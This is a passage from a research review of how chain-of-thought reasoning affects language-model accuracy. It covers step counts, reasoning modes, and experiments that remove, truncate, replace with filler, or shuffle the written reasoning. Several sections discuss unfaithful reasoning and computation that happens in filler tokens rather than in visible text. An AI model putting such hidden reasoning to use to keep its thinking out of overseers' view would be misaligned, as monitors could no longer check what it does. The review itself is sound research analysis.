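| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 94.2 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Plan, then computer | 94.4 | 90.5 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

On GSM8K, the plan alone barely improved accuracy. If the plan counts as an altered chain, its retained share is (42.2 − 39.1) ÷ (96.1 − 39.1), or 5%, for Llama and 11% for GPT-4o mini. The plans were good, since running such programs on a computer gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. The models needed to write down the intermediate results.

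This result fits the fixed-depth argument, but the theorems don't rule out solving such short problems in a single pass. The experiment measures what these models had learned to do without writing out intermediate steps.

With larger numbers, the computer scored 18 to 20 points higher than the ordinary chain of thought, so the models made many arithmetic mistakes even when they wrote everything out. On ordinary GSM8K, the computer had no advantage for either model. The division of labour was also less clear in logic. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday language, Llama 3.1 70B scored between 69.5% and 73.9% in all five conditions. The logic solver could not run about 17% of the model's programs, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses.

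### Accuracy by number of steps

If the chain helps because it holds intermediate results, it should help more on problems that need more of them. Kurtulush tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B, three chat models with no separate reasoning mode. The test used 800 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and all 164 problems from HumanEval, in which the model writes a Python function from a description and a program checks whether it works.

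In the answer-only condition, Kurtulush prompted for direct answers and limited the output length to keep the models from reasoning. The limit was 32 tokens for GSM8K, MMLU and ARC, 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval, compared with 2,048 for answers with a chain of thought. Each cell gives answer-only accuracy, accuracy with the chain, and the gain in points.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
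|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (+68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (+59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 (+67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (+58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (+55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (+4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (+2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (+3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (+0.8) |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 (−28.7) | 51.8 → 61.0 (+9.1) | 62.2 → 85.4 (+23.2) |

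Kurtulush then grouped the GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution. Without a chain, Qwen-2.5-32B correctly answered 54% of the problems with one calculation, 54% of those with two or three, 18% of those with four to six, and 7% of those with seven or more. With a chain, its accuracy stayed between 91% and 98% in every group. The last group has only 14 problems, so 7% is one correct answer. The decline was smoother on MATH, which has larger groups. As the number of equations in the solution rose, answer-only accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4%, while accuracy with a chain fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%.

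Answer-only accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps grew, but accuracy with the chain did not. This is good evidence that the number of steps matters for these models. Problems with more steps are probably harder in other ways too, but if general difficulty were the main cause, accuracy with the chain should also have fallen sharply. As Kurtulush acknowledges, the result doesn't show whether the chain helps because of the content of its steps or because writing more tokens allows extra computation.

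Output limits can create an artificial gain if they cut answers off early. Kurtulush's limit of 32 tokens seems to be long enough, since the scoring program failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.5% of the direct responses outside HumanEval. Kurtulush argues this from the models' good results on MMLU and ARC under the same limit, but that is weak evidence because those tests require only a letter, while a MATH answer may be a long expression. The limit may sometimes be too generous, since 32 tokens leave room for a line of arithmetic before the answer.

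The size of the gain still depends on the procedure. Sprague and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and measured 13.8% accuracy without the chain and 47.2% with it, a gain of 33 points. Kurtulush tested the same model on the same benchmark and measured 4.7% and 63.3%, a gain of 59 points. Both gains are large, but the studies used different prompts, output limits, scoring programs and selections of questions, so it is hard to interpret either figure without knowing the procedure.

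A model may also have seen the test questions during training. If it has memorized some answers, it can give them without the steps, which raises answer-only accuracy and makes the gain from the chain look smaller. Kurtulush checked this for GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which puts new names and numbers into the problems. The gains stayed large, between 60 and 65 points. For Qwen-2.5-32B, however, answer-only accuracy fell by 9.5 points and accuracy with the chain by only 3.6, so the model may have memorized some of the original answers.

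MMLU and ARC had no such check, though it would matter more there. In 2018, no system did significantly better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, while these models get 82% to 95% right without writing out any reasoning. The improvement may come from much greater knowledge of science or from training on the test questions. A model that scores 94.5% without reasoning also has little room to improve. The near-zero gains on ARC are therefore weak evidence that reasoning is useless for science questions.

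The study has a single author, and the largest model has 32 billion parameters. Benchmarks are only roughly assigned to complexity classes, and a second model's labels often differed, though they matched on 96% of GSM8K questions and 87% of MATH questions. The comparison by number of steps doesn't depend on these labels. Kurtulush preregistered the hypotheses, but some results for one model were already in.

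### Reasoning switched on and off

Many newer models have a switch that makes them write a long chain of thought before answering. With the switch off, the model is supposed to answer directly. Comparing the two modes looks like a convenient way to measure the gain from reasoning, because the model stays the same. The table gives figures for three open-weight models.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B in *HRBench*. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports figures for Qwen3-4B, and *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reports them for a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

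| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy on (%) | Accuracy off (%) | Difference (points) | Average output length, on | Average output length, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 23,100 | 12,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GPQA-Diamond | 54.5 | 53.0 | 1.5 | 15,900 | 3,100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MATH-500 | 85.0 | 86.8 | −1.8 | 9,100 | 1,700 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 61.7 | 20.7 | 41.0 | 11,596 | 4,636 |
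| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 53.1 | 42.8 | 10.3 | 7,615 | 1,504 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 92.0 | 82.2 | 9.8 | 4,680 | 1,004 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 15,214 | 6,614 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | GPQA-Diamond | 24.8 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 9,818 | 945 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | MATH-500 | 83.8 | 68.6 | 15.2 | 5,445 | 1,411 |

Most of these differences are much smaller than the 54 to 68 points that Kurtulush found on GSM8K and MATH, because models with reasoning turned off still reasoned in the part of the output meant for the answer. The last column shows this in the token counts. An AIME answer is an integer of at most three digits, yet Qwen3.5-9B wrote 12,800 tokens on average with reasoning off.

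*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes the same behaviour in Qwen3-8B. With reasoning off, the model wrote much longer answers than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode, and still used words such as "Wait", which are typical of a model checking its work. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models may also ignore an explicit instruction to answer directly, or discard a correct answer given in the prompt and start reasoning again.

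Even a fairly short answer can contain a complete chain of thought. With reasoning off, the distilled DeepSeek model scored 72.7% on GSM8K with answers averaging 261 tokens, compared with 85.7% with reasoning on. In the experiments by Sprague and colleagues, models that reasoned step by step on GSM8K reached their answer after roughly 440 to 1,050 characters, or 110 to 260 tokens at about four characters per token. A 2025 reasoning model with reasoning off thus writes about as much as a 2024 model did in a full chain of thought.

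The difference in accuracy with reasoning on and off therefore measures how much a long chain adds to a short one, and it can be far smaller than the full gain from reasoning. Chen and colleagues found a 46-point gap between free and forced answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 on AIME 2025, which gives an idea of how large the underestimate is.

The comparison across models in *HRBench* points the same way. Ning and colleagues averaged the results over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Two models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per answer in the setting with the least reasoning, and they lost the most accuracy there: 24.5 points for Seed-OSS-36B and 11.9 for gpt-oss-20B. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote 1,700 tokens and lost 3.7 points, and Kimi-K2.5, the largest model at 1.1 trillion parameters, wrote 2,400 and lost 1.6. The two Qwen3.5 models wrote 5,500 and 14,000 tokens with reasoning off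 and actually scored higher than with it on. With six models that differ in many other ways, this is only a correlation. (The paper's printed averages for Qwen3.5-9B are 10 points too low in both modes, judging by its five separate scores, but the difference between the modes is right.)

A model's accuracy with reasoning off also depends on how its developers trained that mode. *Path-Lock Expert* compares the standard Qwen3-4B with a modified version that has separate components for the two modes. With reasoning off, the modified model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, about twice the standard model's 20.7%, although its answers were only about a fifth longer. With reasoning on, the modified model scored 60.0% and the standard model 61.7%. The changes in training and design therefore cut the apparent benefit of reasoning from 41 points to 20, mostly by raising accuracy with reasoning off.

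Scores on multiple-choice tests also need to be checked for outputs with no recognisable answer. The distilled DeepSeek model scored 18.2% on GPQA-Diamond with reasoning off and 24.8% with it on. Guessing gives 25% on average, and a guesser would rarely score as low as 18.2% on 198 questions. With reasoning off, some outputs probably contained no answer that the scoring program could recognise. The 6.6-point difference may therefore reflect how often the model produced a readable answer rather than how much science it knew.

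The evidence from GPQA-Diamond is mixed. A long chain of thought raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 10 points and Qwen3.5-9B's by 1.5 points, or three questions. Neither figure measures the gain over answer-only accuracy, because both models also wrote well over a thousand tokens in the comparison condition.

### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

People do some things worse when they think about them or put them into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether language models have the same problem on six such tasks from psychology. Chain of thought clearly lowered accuracy on three of them: picking up a hidden statistical pattern from examples, recognising something in an image, and learning a classification rule that has exceptions. On the other three, it did no harm or helped, so human weaknesses only partly predict those of models.

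In the largest drop that *Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, was 36.3 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4o, which answered directly. The two models were trained differently, so the figure doesn't show how much either would gain or lose from reasoning.

The drop of 28.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B on HumanEval was the only significant loss among the 15 comparisons by Kurtulush, who calls it genuine but unexplained. One reason for caution is that code is itself a sequence of steps, so a model that writes a function straight away is not answering without reasoning in the way that it would on GSM8K. The direct scores also look odd, because the 7-billion-parameter model got 74.4% and the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family only 62.2%. The larger model may have hit the 256-token limit more often, or some problem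 with the scoring may remain.

An early draft of the study had already contained a scoring error, which made a chain of thought appear to lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC. The scoring program recorded the first standalone capital letter from A to D in the output as the answer. When a chain went through the options one by one, that letter was usually A, whatever the model finally chose. After Kurtulush corrected the error, the results showed gains of 0 to 4.6 points instead of losses.

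An error on HumanEval made the chain of thought seem far more useful than it was. The program left control markers in the code, which then failed to run, and this lowered Qwen-2.5-32B's answer-only score from 62.2% to 15.9%.

The prompt can also cause chain of thought to lower accuracy. In one dataset used by Sprague and colleagues, the model must assign people to tasks according to their skills and how well they work together. With instructions alone, chain of thought lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 55.2% to 48.8%. When the prompt also included a worked example, chain of thought raised it from 54.4% to 90.0%. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding the example turned a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 25.6. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the last step of the problem is hard to understand from the instructions but clear from an example.

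Very long chains may reduce accuracy in newer models. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B solved 35.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with reasoning off and 21.6% with it on. On problems from the Codeforces programming competitions, it solved 32.8% with reasoning off and 23.5% with it on. With reasoning on, its outputs averaged more than 16,000 tokens on both sets. Some chains may have reached the maximum output length before the model wrote its program, which would count as a wrong answer even if the reasoning was sound up to that point.

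Another result from the same tests makes it unlikely that reasoning itself was harmful. When a prompt let Qwen3.5-9B adjust how much it reasoned, it wrote less than with reasoning always on and scored higher, with 80.0% instead of 70.0% on AIME 2025 (a difference of only three problems) and 63.1% instead of 54.5% on GPQA-Diamond (17 questions). Always reasoning at full length was not the best setting for this model, so comparing only "on" and "off" can understate how much reasoning can add.

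Other losses seem to come from the reasoning itself. *BrainBench* (2026) tests common sense with questions that are easy to misread at first. Longer reasoning helped when the model had to work out what a speaker really meant. It lowered accuracy on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. In these cases, the model's first answer was sometimes right, but it then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

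*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds something similar on questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer chains were associated with wrong answers. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the errors, which suggests that the length caused some of them, and that the association wasn't only due to models writing more on hard questions. The models also tended to start from the answer options and try to justify one of them. They did better when they had to work out an answer before comparing it with the options.

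## Removing the reasoning or replacing it with filler text

A model can still reason in its answer when its reasoning mode is off. Removal experiments can prevent this by requiring an immediate answer. After the model finishes its chain of thought, researchers delete it, keep only the beginning or replace it with something else, and then make the model answer right away.

### Equations, dots and late reasoning

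The first experiments of this kind changed the prompt instead of deleting text. Wei and colleagues tested three possible reasons why their worked examples raised accuracy. A chain of thought might help because it contains the right equation, so in one version the model wrote only an equation before the answer. The extra tokens might help by giving the model more computation, so in another version it wrote a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. Or the examples might just help the model recall relevant knowledge. They should then help even if the reasoning comes after the answer, where the model can't use it to reach that answer, so a third version put the reasoning there.

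The table shows percent accuracy for the 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS contain word problems with fewer steps than those in GSM8K. In the last-letters task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". In the coin task, it works out whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin |
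|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

Dots and late reasoning worked about as well as no reasoning. This is clearest in the last two columns, where the chain of thought added 72 and 51 points and the dots added less than 2.

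The equation alone did better. It kept about 78% of the gain on SVAMP, 89% on ASDiv and 47% on MAWPS, but it didn't help on GSM8K, where the problems are harder to turn into a single equation. In one example, Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes, scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. With only an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and gave the result as 6. It had taken 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and it also miscalculated the expression, which equals 9, coincidentally the right answer. With a full chain of thought, it worked out 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second half and added the two halves correctly.

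Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter chat model with strings of "..." tokens. The strings varied in length, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains that the model had written for the same question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) reports the same result for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 with other unrelated text, such as "a b c d e" before the answer to a mathematics problem.

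The result from Lanham and colleagues is weaker evidence than it may seem. On seven of their eight tasks, the real chain of thought raised accuracy by less than 5 points or lowered it, so there was little gain for filler text to recover. Only AQuA, a set of algebra problems, was a good test, because the chain of thought raised accuracy there by 15 points.

### Cutting the chain short

A model's answer may already be determined before it writes its reasoning. To see how often this happens, Lanham and colleagues cut off each chain of thought after each sentence, asked the model for its answer at that point, and checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after the full chain.

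The "area over the curve" summarises how much the model's answers change when its chain of thought is cut short. It is 0 if the model gives the same answer wherever the chain is cut. It is higher if the answers often differ from the answer after the full chain, especially if they still differ when the cut comes late.

| Task | Area over the curve | Reasoning gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 15.3 |
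| LogiQA | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.8 |

On AQuA, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and the model rarely settled on its answer before the last two sentences of the chain. On OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Across the tasks other than AQuA, there was little connection between how often the chain changed the answer and how much it improved accuracy.

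On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, the answers with and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and, at any given model size, for easier sums.

Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. They also mention a simpler explanation, that a larger model can already answer more of the questions without writing out any reasoning. Their measure can't show this directly because it counts all matching answers, including cases where the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

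He and colleagues measured accuracy after cutting the chain and counted how often the part they kept already contained the correct answer. They had Qwen3-32B write four chains for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, 120 in total. When they kept the first quarter of each chain, the answer appeared in 19 of the 120 and the model got 16 right. With half of each chain, the answer appeared in 46 and the model got 40 right. With three quarters, it appeared in 82 and the model got 72 right.

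The two counts, 40 right answers and 46 chains containing the right answer, are so close that the model was probably just copying the answer from the chain in most cases. He and colleagues didn't save the chains, so nobody can check whether the 40 right answers came from those 46 chains. AIME answers are also short whole numbers, so the right one may appear by chance in a long calculation. Still, the result calls for caution in interpreting truncation experiments. A model that fails with half its chain couldn't finish the problem in one step from there, but the first half may still have been essential.

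### Reasoning models without their chains

Reasoning models write far more than the chat model that Lanham and colleagues used, and they lose far more accuracy without their chains.

He et al. tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They replaced the chain of thought with neutral filler, random tokens, the question repeated to the same length, or nothing. They then closed the reasoning section, wrote the opening of a boxed final answer and blocked the token that would let the model start reasoning again.

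On MATH-500, filler lowered the accuracy of all four models by 52 to 60 points. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest model scored highest. On AIME, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems, and it could solve almost none without its chain of thought. The choice of replacement changed accuracy by at most 11 points.

The larger model therefore kept more accuracy without its chain of thought, but the chain raised accuracy about as much as it did for the smaller models. Size may not be the only reason, because Qwen3-32B was also trained differently from the other three. He et al. interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of problems that a model can solve without step-by-step computation. Some of it could instead come from memorization, because the MATH problems have been public since 2021.

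Accuracy still depended on the chain-of-thought text after different types of reinforcement learning. He et al. trained further versions of Qwen3 models, some with a reward for correct answers and some with a random reward. They excluded three of the 22 versions from their main comparison because the forced answer stayed the same whatever the chain contained. In the other 19, replacing the chain with filler text lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 29 to 66 points.

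Chen and colleagues extended the test to science and programming, using three open-weight models: OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model wrote chains of thought for AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and the programming-competition problems in CodeElo, and later answered with its own chains changed or removed. Most of the experiments shuffled or masked parts of the text, but one condition removed the chain entirely and another replaced it with random tokens.

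The table shows percent accuracy when the model could write freely before answering and when it had to answer immediately. On programming tasks, the model answered immediately by continuing from the opening of a code block.

| Model | Benchmark | Free: full chain | Free: no chain | Forced: full chain | Forced: no chain | Forced: random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | AIME 2025 | 78.0 | 28.3 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
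| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 91.3 | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 46.3 | 88.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.9 | 32.3 | 58.1 | 35.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 72.2 | 48.5 | 71.2 | 44.4 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPQA-Diamond | 78.3 | 67.2 | 78.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | CodeElo | 55.2 | 49.0 | 55.9 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | CodeElo | 49.1 | 23.2 | 50.3 | 21.8 | 13.7 |
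| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CodeElo | 64.2 | 4.2 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.9 |

When GPT-OSS-120B had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 4.0% on AIME 2025 and from 71.2% to 44.4% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond score was still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could answer some of those questions from knowledge or by ruling out options.

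With forced answers, the chain of thought added 22 to 32 points on GPQA-Diamond for all three models in the table. Switching reasoning modes on and off gave mixed results on this benchmark, but that method still lets models reason in their answers. Written reasoning evidently does help with graduate-level science questions, though less than with competition mathematics.

### What changes when the model may keep writing

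Without its chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 32 points on GPQA-Diamond when it had to answer immediately, but only 11 when it could write freely. Letting the model write freely therefore understated the loss by about two thirds.

The difference between the free and forced procedures varies by model. GPT-OSS-120B scored almost the same under both on all three benchmarks, so it seems to have written little new reasoning when allowed to. OLMo-3.1-32B recovered 28 points on AIME by writing freely, but none on GPQA-Diamond. On CodeElo, removing the chain lowered OLMo's score by 6 points under the free procedure and 48 under the forced one.

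When a model is forced to answer without its reasoning, a score from a single kind of replacement can be too low. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved none of the 408 CodeElo problems without a chain, but it solved 17.9% when random tokens replaced the chain. Random tokens carry no information about the problem, so the model must have been able to solve at least some of them without its reasoning. The empty reasoning section probably disrupted its output, such as the format of the code. GPT-OSS-120B also did better on AIME with random tokens than with nothing, at 12.5% against 4.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, all three models' scores changed by 3 to 8 points in either direction.

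Forced answers measure how much accuracy a particular model loses when it can't reason in writing. Training it to answer directly might recover some of the loss, but nobody knows how much, because the ceiling in the Necessity theorem is unknown for these benchmarks.

### How filler can help

Filler can't give a model more steps in sequence, because a dot carries no result from the last layer back to the first. But dots add positions, and the model can work on a different part of the problem at each one. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a task designed to take advantage of this. The model must decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so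 do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs and 220 triples. With enough dots, the model can process the pairs in parallel, adding one pair at each dot. In the next layer, it can search at each dot for a third string that brings the total to zero. At the final position, it then checks whether any of these searches succeeded.

Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers (four layers, 34 million parameters) on this task. The models could learn it with or without dots when the lists had 6 strings. When the lists had 12, the models scored 100% with dots and 66% without, and 66% is close to guessing on these data. The models without dots trained for five times as many steps, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the gap.

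To check that the model was using the dots to compute its answers, the researchers froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

In another task, the model counts pairs of strings that add up to zero, but all the digits have been shifted by one of ten patterns, and the pattern is given only at the end of the input. The model can't undo the shift while it reads the list, because earlier positions in a transformer can't use later ones. The filler was a second copy of the shifted list, with dots in between. Accuracy was 78.7% without the filler, 93.6% with it, and 95.1% with a chain of thought containing the unshifted strings, so the filler's retained share of the gain was 91%. These figures are from the best of five runs, which varied considerably.

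The same thing could happen with ordinary questions. If a long document comes before the question about it, the model processes the document without access to the question. A second copy of the text would let the model process the document again with the question in context.

Models had difficulty learning to use filler, however. Those trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 strings, no better than without dots. Models learned to use the dots only when half of their training examples had written-out chains that split the work into independent parts, as computation with dots requires. When the chains instead had steps that depended on earlier results, the models failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained only on final answers stayed at chance with filler too.

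In most solutions that people write, each step uses the one before, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They saw no reason in principle why later models couldn't.

### Filler and repeated questions in newer models

Two studies from July 2026 report that some newer models do benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested large models that were not specially trained to use filler, and found higher accuracy across several tasks, models and types of filler. The gain grew as the filler got longer, then levelled off, and shrank when the filler was very long.

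*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also found that filler can beat answering immediately, but never by as much as a written chain of thought. The effect depended heavily on the type of filler and the prompt. The study tested 17 types on Qwen3-235B with multiplications of four-digit numbers, and some types helped only when the prompt also contained ten worked examples. In one set of multiplication runs, accuracy was 90.6% without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5 points, while lists of words such as animals, fruits or colours lowered it to almost zero. With so many types tested, a 1.5-point gain for one of them could easily be luck.

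Filler could plausibly help with multiplication, since a model can multiply the separate digits in parallel before adding the results. On arithmetic with several sequential steps, the model scored close to zero with every type of filler. This fits the idea that filler adds parallel work, but the evidence is weak because the model could barely do the task.

So the finding from 2022 and 2023 that filler doesn't help no longer holds as a general rule, although it was right for the models researchers tested then. Filler still doesn't replace a chain of thought in any of these studies.

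In all 19 versions of Qwen3 that He and colleagues kept, accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.6 to 8.6 points lower with neutral filler than with an empty chain, though they don't discuss this comparison. Repeating the question raised accuracy over an empty chain in 12 versions and lowered it in six, with differences between −0.8 and +4.8 points. Many of these versions are snapshots from the same training run, so the 19 results aren't independent, and differences of a point or two could be chance.

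These models have 4 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Qwen3-235B, and smaller models may be less able to use filler. The filler may also have been too long. He and colleagues made it as long as the chain it replaced, which could reach 8,192 tokens for the smaller models and 16,384 for the 14-billion-parameter one. *Reading Between the Dots* found that the gain shrinks when filler is very long. If that holds for these models, shorter filler might have done better.

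## Scrambling, masking and corrupting the reasoning

To find out which parts of a chain of thought a model uses, researchers can shuffle the text, hide some of its characters or add errors, instead of deleting it all. Damaging a finished chain reduces accuracy surprisingly little, mostly because the model can still find the answer in it. The effects are quite different when the model has to continue reasoning from the damaged text, or when it is trained to reason on such text.

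### Shuffling lines, words and tokens

Chen and colleagues shuffled the chains from their removal tests and again forced the models to answer immediately. In the sample chain with the answer 70, one line reads "Thus the required sum is 21+49 = 70." Shuffling the lines moves it intact to a random place in the chain. Shuffling words within lines leaves the line where it is but might turn it into "sum 70. is 21+49 Thus required = the". Shuffling all the words scatters them over the whole chain, and shuffling the tokens also breaks up words made of several tokens. The table shows percent accuracy.

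| Model | Benchmark | Original chain | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled within lines | All words shuffled | All tokens shuffled | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | AIME 2025 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | AIME 2025 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 58.1 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 35.9 |
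| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 71.2 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPQA-Diamond | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | CodeElo | 55.9 | 46.3 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | CodeElo | 50.3 | 43.4 | 36.0 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CodeElo | 63.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 |

Changing the order of the lines made almost no difference in mathematics and little in science, where the largest loss was 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues put the loss below half a point for all models and subjects, but their figures for programming show losses of 2.5 to 9.6 points. Order may matter more in programming because a program takes up many lines that have to be in the right order, whereas a model can copy a number from a single line.

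OLMo and DeepSeek did as well on AIME when all the words in the chain of thought were shuffled as when they were in order, even though a person couldn't read the shuffled text. Part of the reason may be that shuffling can leave a calculation intact. If the shuffling program splits the text at spaces, it treats "21+49" as one word.

GPT-OSS-120B lost much more. Its retained share of the reasoning gain after word shuffling was

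AIME 2025: (62.2 − 4.0) ÷ (91.3 − 4.0) = 67%

GPQA-Diamond: (55.6 − 44.4) ÷ (71.2 − 44.4) = 42%

The model lost 29 points in mathematics (AIME) and 16 in science (GPQA-Diamond), but the science loss was a larger share of its gain, because the gain in science was smaller. The standard error of the share is about 4 percentage points for AIME and 17 for GPQA-Diamond, so this difference could be chance. However, the other two models, OLMo and DeepSeek, show the same pattern. They kept their whole gain on AIME, but only 55% and 71%, respectively, of their gain on GPQA-Diamond.

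The form of the answers may explain the difference. An AIME answer is a number that often appears several times in the chain. A GPQA-Diamond answer is one of four letters, and all four appear in a chain that covers every option. Once the words are out of order, it's hard to tell which letter was the final answer.

Shuffled words were far more useful than random ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced each word with one drawn at random according to the word frequencies in the chain, no model scored above 3.3% on AIME. This is puzzling because, if the frequencies came from the same chain, the new text would contain roughly the same words in a random order, including several 70s, and should have worked nearly as well as shuffled text. The frequencies may instead have come from many chains pooled together.

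Shuffling the tokens removed nearly all the benefit on AIME. In tests of Qwen3-32B and the three distilled DeepSeek models, He and colleagues found the same. Shuffling sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark. Shuffling tokens lowered accuracy to 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, about the same as with an empty chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. They think the model would have to restore the token order before it could find the answer, which is serial work that one forward pass can't do. A simpler explanation is that once the tokens are shuffled, nothing marks one number as the answer.

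The same held for 18 of the 19 Qwen3 versions that He and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, where shuffling sentences changed accuracy on MATH-500 by less than 4 points. The exception, Qwen3-8B after 255 training steps with a reward for correct answers, fell from 78.2% to 69.0%. With shuffled tokens it scored 7.9%, below the 27.4% it reached with an empty chain, so a badly damaged chain can be worse than none. After 45 steps with the same reward, Qwen3-8B lost only 1.4 points from sentence shuffling. Longer training may have made the model more sensitive to the form of its chain, but one version is too little evidence to be sure.

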